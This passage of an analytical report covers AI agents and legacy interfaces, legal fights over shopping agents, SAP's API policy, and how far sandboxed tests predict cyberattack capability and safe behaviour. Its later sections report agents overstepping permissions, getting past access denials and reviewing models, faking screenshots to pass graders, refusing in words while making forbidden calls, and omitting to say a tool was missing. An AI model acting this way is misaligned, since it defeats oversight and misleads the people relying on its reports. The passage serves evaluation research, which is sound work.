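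The court also thought that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Amazon tried again to block Perplexity, but on 10 September the appeals court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute and two branches of the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's reading of the law, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

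But the ruling is narrow. The court said it was not setting up "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and the result might have been different if Perplexity's own servers had contacted Amazon's. So for now, an agent that clicks in the user's browser faces less legal risk than one that calls a site's internal addresses from its developer's servers, even if those calls are faster and cheaper.

The court also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service as a private contract. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was contradicted by data from Perplexity's own servers.

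Amazon began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to capture and store customers' login details, and collects data from their accounts. It also says agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages and show people products that don't reflect their shopping history. Amazon thinks an agent that buys things for customers should respect a shop's decision not to take part, and it compares agents and shops to food delivery apps and restaurants.

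Meta had already said when it launched Muse that the assistant "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". According to FindLaw, Perplexity argues that Amazon is more worried about shoppers seeing fewer advertisements than about security. Amazon disputes this and says it fears a "degraded shopping experience".

Amazon's terms, as Cooley describes them, bar even agents that identify themselves from customers' accounts. Login details are a serious concern, but if Amazon cared only about identification and security, its terms would probably give well-behaved agents some way to buy things. The ban suggests that Amazon wants to choose its partners, though it doesn't prove Perplexity right about advertising.

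Rules like these also give companies a reason to hide their agents. Perplexity declined to send the label that would have let Amazon recognise Comet and block it. But hiding may not work for long. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself either, yet Muse's users began seeing a notice about "an unauthorized AI agent", so Amazon must have found another way to recognise it.

### Bots in nursing-home records

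An older dispute, between PointClickCare and Real Time Medical Systems, began before AI agents could use ordinary software well. PointClickCare makes software that nursing homes use to keep patients' medical records. Real Time analyses those records and alerts the homes to possible complications. It collects the data with automated users, or bots, and its executives told the court it had done so for ten years, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Real Time Medical Systems scores appeals win in information blocking lawsuit*.

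PointClickCare then began showing some users CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. These were "indecipherable", according to the court papers. PointClickCare also blocked user accounts. It said it had to protect patients' data and keep its systems running well. Real Time sued, arguing that this was information blocking, which the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 defines as intentionally interfering with access to electronic health information, with certain exceptions.

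In July 2024 a district court ordered PointClickCare to remove some of the restrictions. The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld the order in March 2025. Reed Smith's *Information blocking victory in favor of access to health data* describes the ruling as one of the first to analyse the information-blocking rules. McDermott Will & Emery's *PointClickCare Denied En Banc Hearing to Overturn Preliminary Injunction* reports that in April the court declined to have all its judges reconsider the case.

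The order is preliminary. It means the courts think Real Time is likely to win, and PointClickCare has to allow access while the case continues. In June 2025 PointClickCare asked the district court to dismiss the case, according to Law360.

healthapiguy, in *The Real Time Medical Systems v. PointClickCare Casebook*, calls automated access a long-standing "gray area" in healthcare. Outside developers suspect that makers of record systems use technical barriers to favour their own products. PointClickCare has allies too. Groups representing hospitals and health-data companies told the appeals court that the order creates a financial burden for the health system, as Law360 reports. If anyone may send bots, the record keeper has to pay for the extra load and security, while the bots' owners sell the results.

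The difference between Real Time's legal position and Perplexity's is a good reason not to generalise from either case. Perplexity won its appeal because the anti-hacking law did not cover what it had done, but Amazon may still block Comet by technical means. Real Time can rely on a law that limits what the owner may block. An agent that works with American medical records may therefore have a claim to be let in that a shopping agent lacks, at least when it acts for the nursing home or hospital whose records it uses.

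### SAP's rules for agents

SAP has built many of the interfaces that agents need, but it wants to control how agents use them. In spring 2026 it issued a new API policy (SAP, 2026), with the stated aims of protecting its systems' "health and security", promoting equitable access and preventing misuse. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) says the policy restricts three things unless customers use routes that SAP has endorsed: letting other companies' agents call SAP's APIs to plan, choose or carry out actions; moving large amounts of data to other systems; and using intermediate software to get around these rules. Enforcement was due to begin on 9 June.

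SAP's explanation is partly technical. An agent can request thousands of records in an hour, while a clerk might open a few dozen. In a presentation on the policy, SAP says automated AI traffic creates sudden peaks its APIs "were never built to absorb". It also warns of "shadow agents", which can get past the usual security controls. SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, said the company must slow down an API when "millions of calls" arrive, according to ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access*.

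Heavy traffic is a real problem, but it doesn't justify every part of the policy. SAP could limit the number of calls from any agent, regardless of who made it. Restricting which agents may plan and choose actions needs a different justification, such as the risk that an unfamiliar agent will run legitimate functions in a harmful order. Forrester sees a commercial motive. It argues that the policy steers customers towards SAP's own products and warns of a "pricing cliff" in 2027. SAP sells tools for building agents, so it stands to gain if access becomes harder for rival agents.

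DSAG, the German-speaking SAP user group, called for clarification of SAP's API policy in April (*New SAP API Policy*, 2026). By the end of June, SAP was telling customers that most of them would notice little change. ASUG, an American user group, reports that custom code and published APIs used as documented were unaffected, and that only one interface was on the forbidden list. Christof Momm, a software architect at SAP, said the company was building new and better ways into its systems.

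In October SAP's technology chief, Philipp Herzig, described an "open strategy". He told Tredger (*SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule*, 2026) that other companies' agents can work fully with SAP's systems through its agent gateway. This answers the criticism that SAP is shutting agents out, but not that it is becoming a gatekeeper, since SAP controls the gateway that agents must use. Much depends on what SAP charges for using the gateway and whether rival agents can do as much as SAP's own.

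For companies that use SAP's software, such a gateway could provide some of what Peng wants from an official API, including limits on what each agent may do. But SAP would set some of those limits, rather than leaving them all to the company that owns the data.

### Ways around a reluctant owner

An agent that can use a program's existing screen works without any changes by the program's maker. GitHub (2026) added computer use to Copilot, its AI assistant, on Windows and macOS in October 2026. Copilot can click, type and scroll in desktop programs, including "legacy and GUI-only software" that has no API, command line or MCP connection. The feature is a public preview, and GitHub gives no success rates for it. Still, a large software company evidently expects people to want agents that can operate old programs.

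Copilot asks the user for approval before it takes control of a program, and an organisation can turn the feature off. The maker of the old program can't turn the feature off. It could forbid agents in its licence, but it would have trouble detecting them in a program that runs on the customer's own computer. If the maker closed years ago, there may be nobody to object.

Screen agents may also make owners less likely to build an agent interface. In the worked example, the interface might save $2 per task compared with using a clerk. If a screen agent already does the work cheaply, the interface might save only another 50 cents per task, which would reduce the gain to $30,000. That would not cover the build cost even if there were no risk of an outage. A good enough screen agent could therefore keep the old screen in use for years, along with its silent failures and poor controls.

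AI can also cut the cost of changing the system. ANIS, the wrapper-building system from Wu and colleagues, took about a day per program. Similar agents could help translate old code into a modern language, and might be especially useful where few people can still read the original. But in the worked example, if the outage risk is 1%, an owner who cut the build cost by three quarters would merely break even, because most of the expected cost comes from the possible outage.

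To persuade a cautious owner, AI would have to make the change safer as well as cheaper. An agent could run past transactions through the old and new versions of a system and investigate every difference, tedious work that people tend to cut short. This would catch many mistakes, but not those in rules that apply only in circumstances the old transactions don't include, such as a type of tax refund that nobody has claimed for years. The owner would still have to decide when the tests were good enough, and a regulator might have to agree.

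Pressure from customers is harder to measure. SAP reassured its customers within months but kept the policy, and nobody outside SAP can say how much their complaints had to do with the reassurances. Customers have the most influence when they can leave. Moving a large company's accounts or a nursing home's records to another supplier is slow and expensive, so the makers of those systems can refuse agents for longer than a shop could if its rivals let agents in. Amazon can hold out longer than other shops because so many people already buy there.

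### How far organisations set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities, though they expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly. On this account, even an agent that could operate any system would spread only as fast as owners rewrote their rules, trained their staff and decided who was responsible for mistakes.

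GAO's findings fit this argument, since agencies put off work on critical systems for years even when auditors had told them it was urgent. But nearly all of that delay came before AI agents could do much of the work, when modernisation needed scarce programmers and large budgets. The findings may be a poor guide to what happens when it needs fewer programmers and less money.

A stronger reply is that screen agents let people skip some of the slowest steps. Because these agents use the same screen as a person, they can work while a system's owner is still deciding what to do. An employee can turn on Copilot without a new API or engineers to install one. Customers were sending Muse to shop on Amazon before the company had agreed to anything, so Amazon had to act to keep the agent out.

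That reply is weaker where mistakes are serious. A tax agency can refuse to give an agent a login, and a hospital can turn off computer use on every machine it manages. Even if they let an agent in, they may want a person to check each change, which would use up much of the time saved. Kapoor and colleagues are most likely to be right about systems like the Treasury's, and least likely to be right about an office program that someone can open on a laptop and let an agent use the same day.

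## What tests in clean environments say about dangerous capabilities

Someone could use an AI agent to attack a tax agency even if the agency refuses to give agents a login. Governments and AI developers therefore want to know in advance whether an agent could do serious damage, for example by breaking into a company's network. They mostly test this in idealized environments, with simulated networks and good tools. The results may overstate the danger if real targets are harder to work with, or understate it if someone later gives the agent better tools than the testers did.

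### Capability and affordances

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, have proposed terms for this problem. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, define an agent's contextual capabilities as what it could do right now with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do with any further affordances it could obtain from its present position. Its absolute capabilities are everything it could do if it had whatever affordances it needed. So

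contextual ⊆ reachable ⊆ absolute

Suppose an agent knows how to write database commands but can use the accounting program only through a remote desktop. Changing every supplier's address with one command is an absolute capability of the agent but not a contextual one. It is also a reachable capability if the agent can find and open a command line on the server.

A new tool doesn't change an agent's absolute capabilities, but it expands its affordances, or what the agent can do and reach. Sharkey and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine models more closely as either capabilities or affordances grow. They also want an audit before a developer gives a model a new plugin, releases it to more people or changes its guardrails.

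An agent that completes a task in a test has the absolute capability to do it, but a failure is less informative because the agent may lack the ability or only the tools. Sharkey and colleagues warn against treating tests of behaviour alone as a guarantee.

### The argument that tests overstate the danger

An agent's success in a test that supplies suitable tools doesn't imply that it would succeed against real targets, which often lack such tools. But a sceptic who claims that the agent would fail against those targets must also assume that neither the agent nor its user could supply what is missing.

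The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs two exercises that can be used to check these claims. "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines, in 32 steps from first exploration to full control. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives the latest published scores on both.

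| Model | Company network | Industrial control system |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts | not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

No model had completed either exercise before April 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since May, so the scores probably understate what current agents can do.

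AISI helped the agents by telling them to attack, starting them inside the network and allowing each attempt up to 100 million tokens. But the easy targets helped them more. The simulated networks are small and have no defenders or defensive software, and agents face no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI says it therefore cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

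An attacker who gets into a company network usually finds ordinary computers with command lines, which agents use well, so the claim that real targets lack suitable tools is weak there. The claim is more plausible for old terminals and physical equipment. In Cooling Tower, the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary computers that stand between the attacker and the control system. GPT-5.5 did too, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. These failures at first seemed to support the claim, but they were no evidence that agents are bad with industrial controls. The later version of Mythos Preview succeeded three times, which is some evidence that agents can handle such controls, at least in a simulation.

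Real networks often have defenders, and they make a large difference. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes tests on several simulated networks with and without AI agents defending them. Attacking agents succeeded 41% to 100% of the time without a defender and 0% to 55% of the time with one. In a military scenario with 15 machines, a defender running on Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all of them. In a business scenario, the same defender did not stop the attacker, but it tripled the time the attacker needed and reduced the number of machines taken over by 45%.

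A test without defenders can therefore overstate the danger to a well-defended network, whatever tools the agent has. It overstates the danger less for a firm where nobody watches the logs, because such a firm is more like AISI's simulated company than like a network that a frontier model defends around the clock.

Results from real software are mixed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. Irregular, a security firm that tested the model with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that it solved 86 (38%) of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, which use real systems. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34 (15%), and neither model solved any in the hardest group. The two tests differ in difficulty as well as realism, so the 62-point gap between Astra's scores does not measure how much realism lowers an agent's score.

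Skills from the exercises seem to carry over to some extent. In another project, AISI had several frontier models look for weaknesses in an environment that mirrored one in real use. One model found a five-step attack that would let an ordinary user reach other people's data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The model's tokens cost less than £150. AISI describes the skills involved as similar to those its exercises test.

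OpenAI now rates Astra's cyber capability as "Critical", meaning that, "with the right tools and access", it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. A sceptic could agree with OpenAI about everything Astra did in testing and still disagree about how often an attacker would have the right tools and access.

### How ability varies with the kind of work

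METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has compared their time horizons across domains. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes at a given rate, usually 50%. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes in software and reasoning, but 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use. At that ratio, a model that could handle 100-minute programming tasks would manage screen tasks of only one to two and a half minutes.

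A factor of 40 to 100 is a smaller lag than it sounds, because horizons in software were doubling about every four months. It equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so computer use was roughly two years behind if it was improving at the same rate.

METR warned that its figure for any single benchmark was noisy, and its label "visual" is also too simple. The computer-use data came from OSWorld and WebArena. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent that types commands and never sees the screen does about as well on OSWorld as the same model using the screen, in about half the steps. Trouble with visual input alone therefore can't explain the short horizons. Epoch AI also reports that OSWorld has changed over time, with one update affecting most of its instructions, and that about a tenth of its tasks depend on live data.

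The comparison is also from July 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then. Claude Fable 5.1 fully completed 41.7% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, where the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. An agent with a two-minute horizon would have completed almost none of them.

Nobody has published an equally broad comparison for current models, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still reports that horizons differ between domains. METR's main tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, where agents can work with text and commands. A horizon of several hours on those tasks is weak evidence of how long an agent could work through a remote desktop, but better evidence of what it could do in a cyberattack, much of which also consists of text and commands.

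### The argument that tests understate the danger

A test can also underestimate an agent's ability if the testers use a worse harness than a determined user would build, or give the agent too little time.

AISI limits each attempt at its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. It estimates that six of these tasks would take an expert more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six within the limit, and when AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. A tester who had seen only the limited runs could have concluded that the sixth task was too hard for GPT-5.5.

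The harness can matter just as much. Li and colleagues' benchmark, WeaveBench, has 114 tasks that each require both the screen and the command line. In one, the agent notices a burst of errors on a website's monitoring page, corrects the server's settings file and returns to the page to check the fix. A typical successful attempt takes 76 tool calls and involves 16 switches between the screen and the command line. Li and colleagues added the same screen controls to several existing harnesses and ran the same models in each.

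| Harness | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 41.2% | 14.9% |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 13.2% | 35.1% |
| OpenClaw (open source) | 35.1% | 33.3% |

Each model did worst in the rival company's harness. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 13.2% in Codex, less than a third of its best score, which was also the highest that any model achieved. The 13.2% is a correct measure of that combination of model and harness, but a very poor guide to what the model could do in a carefully chosen harness. OpenAI's unnamed changes to the harness for ARC-AGI-3 raise the same problem in reverse.

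When Li and colleagues took away one of the two interfaces, scores fell to at most 1.8% with only the screen and 3.5% with only commands. A large drop was expected because they chose tasks that need both. But with only the screen, the agents failed because screenshots filled the model's context window (the amount of material it can take in at once) before the agents could finish. A user could probably fix that by having the harness discard old screenshots.

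Determined users can improve a harness without the developer's help, and with an open-weight model they can change the model too. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. It got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones. A full attempt cost about $46, which is cheap enough to try many versions of a harness. Developers also can't stop users from removing a model's safeguards once they have downloaded it.

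An agent may build the missing tools itself, since agents already write wrappers for programs that lack good interfaces. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a more worrying case, in which a very capable system whose only link to the outside is a terminal for talking to researchers might persuade them to give it internet access. Its contextual capabilities would be small at the start, but its reachable capabilities could be dangerously large.

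However, agents need trial and error to build a tool, and they have little opportunity for it on a hostile target. On a live network, a few failed attempts might alert the owner. The agent that built wrappers in Wu and colleagues' study had a running copy of each program to experiment on. In the simulated robot tests, unlimited restarts nearly doubled GPT-6 Astra's success rate.

Much therefore depends on whether the attacker can get a copy of the target. Anyone can install a popular web server at home and let an agent fail to break into it a thousand times, but hardly anyone outside the Treasury could do that with its COBOL systems. This gives rare old systems some protection, but it is unreliable because many of them also have unfixed weaknesses.

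### Which way a test errs

The direction of the error depends on the interface in the test and the interface in use.

| | Rich interface in use | Poor interface in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Rich interface in the test** | Little error from the interface; the test may still overstate danger if real targets have defenders | Overstates danger, unless the agent or its user can build the missing tools |
| **Poor interface in the test** | Understates danger | Roughly right for now; understates danger once somebody builds better tools |

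AISI's company network belongs in the top left cell for most real companies, so its lack of defenders matters more than its tools. A test in which an agent shuts down a factory through a set of functions would belong in the top right if the real factory had only switches and dials. A test of Claude Opus 4.7 in Codex belongs in the bottom left, because people can run the same model in Claude Code.

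Even in the bottom right cell, where test and use seem to match, the two interfaces can be poor in different ways. If an agent fails a test because screenshots fill its context window, that failure doesn't show how it would do on an old terminal, which displays only a little text at a time.

The interfaces available to an agent can also change after the test. If a company tests an agent on the screens of its accounting program and then adds an API, the agent's contextual capabilities grow even though the model hasn't changed. Auditing each new affordance, as Sharkey and colleagues recommend, would catch this.

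For a target with a poor interface, the two arguments come down to one unknown quantity. Let *q* be the chance that the agent or its user manages to get good tools for that target. Then

chance of success = *q* · *S*_rich + (1 − *q*) · *S*_poor

where *S*_rich and *S*_poor are the success rates with good tools and without them. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent succeeds 60% of the time with good tools and 5% without. If *q* is 10%, it succeeds 10.5% of the time overall. If *q* is 80%, it succeeds 49% of the time. Someone who thinks tests overstate danger is assuming that *q* is low, and someone who thinks they understate it is assuming that *q* is high.

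The exercises described here measure *S*_rich or *S*_poor but not *q*. To estimate *q*, testers could give an agent a poor interface, a copy of the target and a few days, and see whether it builds a better interface. They could then repeat the test without the copy to measure how much a system is protected by being unusual.

### Errors in scoring

Even with the right interface, a test can score an agent incorrectly, because the checker may pass an agent that didn't do the task or fail one that did.

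WeaveBench shows how much false passes can inflate a score. GPT-5.5 passed 53.5% of the tasks when a grader looked only at the finished work. Li and colleagues then had a second AI model review the files, screenshots, logs and record of actions. This judge gave an attempt no credit if it found strong evidence of a forbidden shortcut, such as a faked screenshot, an invented measurement or a mock version of the service the agent was meant to use. GPT-5.5's score fell to 33.3%, a net loss of 23 of its 61 apparent passes.

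A test of dangerous capabilities should distinguish between shortcuts that fake a result and those that achieve it by breaking the rules. An agent that fakes a screenshot of a repaired server hasn't repaired it, so counting the attempt as a pass overstates what the agent can do. But an agent that reaches the goal by a forbidden route has still reached it. A benchmark of office work should penalise that, while an estimate of break-in risk should count it as a success because attackers don't follow rules.

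Other errors make agents look weaker than they are. Dong, Ma and colleagues re-examined 150 recorded failures for *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*. In 16 of them, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected the result, and in seven more, the task could not be completed as set. The rates differed widely between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Failures examined | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
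| WebArena | 23 | 21.7% |
| AssistantBench (questions on the live web) | 23 | 21.7% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 17.5% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (office workflows) | 24 | 0% |

The differences are uncertain because the samples are so small. The 95% confidence interval for all five benchmarks together runs from 10.4% to 22.0%. One OSWorld task was to report the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery. On WebArena, an agent listed the right five books, but the checker marked the answer wrong.

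Some attempts on AssistantBench ended at a CAPTCHA. Dong and colleagues reasonably don't blame the agents for this, but a CAPTCHA is less clearly an error than the other problems that make a task "broken", because agents would also meet CAPTCHAs on the live web. An estimate of what an agent could do there should count them as obstacles.

False failures matter most when scores are low, which is when a test of dangerous capabilities is most likely to reassure people. Dong and colleagues found that checkers had rejected valid work in 10.7% of recorded failures. At that rate, an agent with a reported score of 20% would have succeeded on about 29% of the tasks, while an agent with a reported 86% would gain only 1.5 points. False passes have the opposite effect. If 23 in every 61 passes were also false, as for GPT-5.5 on WeaveBench, correcting both errors would put the first agent at about 21%.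 These rates come from different benchmarks, so the calculation only illustrates how two large errors can offset each other and leave a plausible score.

### Benchmark rank and real work

Models can also be tested on work that somebody needs done. Epoch AI, a research group that runs and reviews benchmarks, gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as designing a graphic or drafting a short article, and marked the results by the standard it sets for employees.

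*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. The paper calls 65% a failed task because an employee's work with that many faults would go back for revision. For instance, Astra set the token limit in one experiment so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these blanks as an important finding about the models it was testing.

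Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six met the standard, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, a ranking that combines many benchmarks.

Benchmark rank was a fair guide to which models would do best on the work tasks, though a high rank did not mean that a model could do the job. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Astra shared first place on the index with Claude Opus 5.5 when the October results appeared, and Fable 5.1 was close behind, tied with Gemini 4 Argon. Astra and Fable 5.1 also led on the work tasks. With so few models and tasks, one could not expect the two rankings to match exactly.

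The results probably make the models look a little worse than they are. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If Epoch AI drops each task that models learn to do, the average score will stay below 100% however much the models improve.

The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. A cyberattack is closer to coding than to designing a graphic, since the attacker either gets into the machine or doesn't. An attacker also needs less reliability than an employer. Epoch AI can't hand a job to an agent that gets it right three times in ten, but an attacker who can try five times with the same odds has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7⁵), if the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures. If a defender spots the first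 failed attempt and blocks any more, the chance falls to 30%.

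## What tests in clean environments say about safe behaviour

An owner about to give an agent access to an accounting program wants to know whether it will refuse a fraudulent request, and whether it will stay within its job when the job turns out to be hard. Tests of dangerous capabilities don't measure this, because testers tell the agent to do as much harm as it can. Developers mostly check for safe behaviour in chat, with documented functions or on clean copies of office software, and that behaviour may not carry over to a different interface. The agent may have learned to refuse requests in conversation but not when it operates a program by clicking. If it finds no proper way to do a job, it may take an improper one. It may also have behaved well only because the setting looked like a test.

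### Refusing in chat and refusing to act

In 2024, Kumar and colleagues gave GPT-4o harmful requests in chat and while it controlled a web browser. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), it went along with 12% of them in chat and 74% in the browser. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) recount in *Mind the GAP* that the browser agent pursued 98 of 100 requests after people reworded them. GPT-4o is several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence about current agents, but researchers have since made closer comparisons.

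Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 384 harmful requests in three matching versions. The first was plain chat, the second gave the model tools such as `change_grade` and `initiate_wire_transfer`, and the third added pressure to comply. Fixed rules marked a tool call as unsafe if, for example, it asked for protected data or left out a required approval. The table's last two columns count only requests that the model had refused in chat.

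| Model | Refused in chat | Then made an unsafe call with tools | The same, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 65.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen went back on its refusals more than twice as often. A system prompt that stressed safety helped every model, though Qwen still made an unsafe call on 39% of the requests it had refused.

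Command R looks the safest, partly because it seldom used tools. It made a call on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. On harmless requests it used a tool 40% of the time, compared with 83% for Llama. Dividing each model's rate of unsafe calls by its rate of tool use on harmless requests gives 0.28 for Command R and 0.35 for Llama, so most of Command R's apparent advantage disappears.

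Agents that work through a screen could also easily seem safe only because they are incapable. An agent that can't find the Save button won't redirect a supplier's payments to a fraudster, and a tester who counts only completed harm will record this as good behaviour. A later model that can find the button may do the harm even if it is just as inclined to refuse.

The versions with tools also mentioned those tools by name, so the wording changed along with the interface, and Gupta and colleagues say they can't separate the two effects. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests wording is not the whole explanation. Much of the change appeared as soon as a model had a tool available, before anyone told it to act. The models still recognised harmful requests but applied a different threshold for refusing them.

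Gupta and colleagues also examined a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing in chat. In four of the five models, this activity was weaker when tools were available. Restoring it to its chat level eliminated 13 to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma. This was mostly because the models stopped calling tools, not because they made safer calls, so a remedy of this kind would also make an agent less useful.

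These five models are old or small by current standards, but leading models have the same problem. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six from early 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and every one sometimes refused in words while making the forbidden call anyway. One wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols but still queried the patient records. The six models did this 219 times in total even when the system prompt told them to check that each action was authorised. The scoring was strict, since in four of the six domains any call to a tool that returned sensitive data counted as forbidden.

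Apart from the 2024 browser study, all of this evidence comes from function calls. Developers test screen use separately. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as Anthropic's other recent models. OpenAI ran several models on screen tasks chosen to provoke mistakes, and found harmful outcomes in 2.4% of cases for GPT-6 Astra, 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI designed this benchmark, and its own model had the lowest rate, although its older model had the highest.

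OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes similar tests in email, messaging and sales programs, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant cases and Astra in 6.8%. In most of these failures the agent was careless while working for an honest user, so they don't show whether a model that refuses a harmful request in chat would also refuse it when operating a computer through the screen.

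A direct test would use the same request with each interface. A tester could ask an agent to change a supplier's bank details to the requester's own account, first in chat, then with `update_supplier`, then through the accessibility tree and then through a remote desktop. Making an equivalent honest request in each setting would show how much of the apparently safe behaviour came from an inability to do the task.

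### When the proper route is closed

An agent with no harmful instructions can still do harm if it is trying to finish a task and can't find a legitimate way. OpenAI tested for this after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in which earlier models had overstepped while working on very hard security problems. It took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and added an easier target that the agent had no permission to attack in the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

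Both models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and OpenAI picked the problems because they were nearly or completely impossible. Astra solved 1.3% of them legitimately. The system card puts Sol's figure at 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on imitations of this test but did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, so the result is some evidence that this training generalised. But the test covers only two planted targets, and OpenAI warns that a rate of zero there doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

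The UK's AISI gave Astra difficult security challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 attempts, Astra went outside the challenge, for instance by attacking unrelated simulated open-source projects. When AISI reworded the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 in 500.

The next table shows these results alongside those from two other tests in the system card. Each figure is the share of attempts in which the model tried to get past the limit.

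| What stood in the way | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewing model blocked the action and warned against similar ones | 5% | 0% |
| The environment blocked it, for example with "access denied" | 64% | 19% |
| Nothing, but the target was plainly outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Nothing, and the instructions did not mention internet access | not tested | 12% |
| Nothing, but the instructions ruled out internet access | not tested | 0.4% |

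The tests differ in stakes and difficulty, so comparisons between rows are rough, except between the last two, where AISI changed little but the wording. Astra generally kept to limits best when someone had spelled them out. An "access denied" error leaves it unclear whether another route would be acceptable.

Old software often explains little about why an action is blocked. A button may be greyed out because the clerk lacks permission or only because a field is blank. An agent that treats every obstacle as a technical problem will look for a way around both. This suggests that agents would overstep their permissions more often on poor interfaces than on good ones, though none of these tests compared the two.

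Agents also overstep in ordinary work, though rarely. OpenAI had Astra continue many of its staff's past coding tasks in simulation. In one, the user wanted fake accounts added to a workspace for testing. The normal function denied access, so Astra created the accounts directly in the database without asking. An agent that can reach the accounting program's records could bypass a locked bank-details screen in the same way.

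When a missing tool makes a task impossible, the agent should say so. OpenAI gave models questions that needed a web search and disabled the search tool. At maximum effort, Sol failed to mention in its answer that the tool was unavailable ten times as often as Astra. This is a clear improvement on the small agents in Lv and colleagues' study, which made up answers when an essential tool stopped working.

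### Side effects in OSWorld 2.0

A benchmark score can hide this behaviour because an agent can finish the work correctly and still cause damage. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore includes separate safety reports for some of its tasks. One agent uploaded a project to GitLab as instructed but exposed a secret key stored in one of the files. Another noticed that the disk had about 398 MB left, downloaded 372 MB of audio for a mixing task anyway, and filled the disk.

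The benchmark's designers also reviewed every attempt by two models and counted the tasks in which each model had worked around the program it was given. The indented rows overlap because an agent could do several of these things in one task.

| Tasks out of 108 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Read hidden data inside a program or browser | 16 | 14 |
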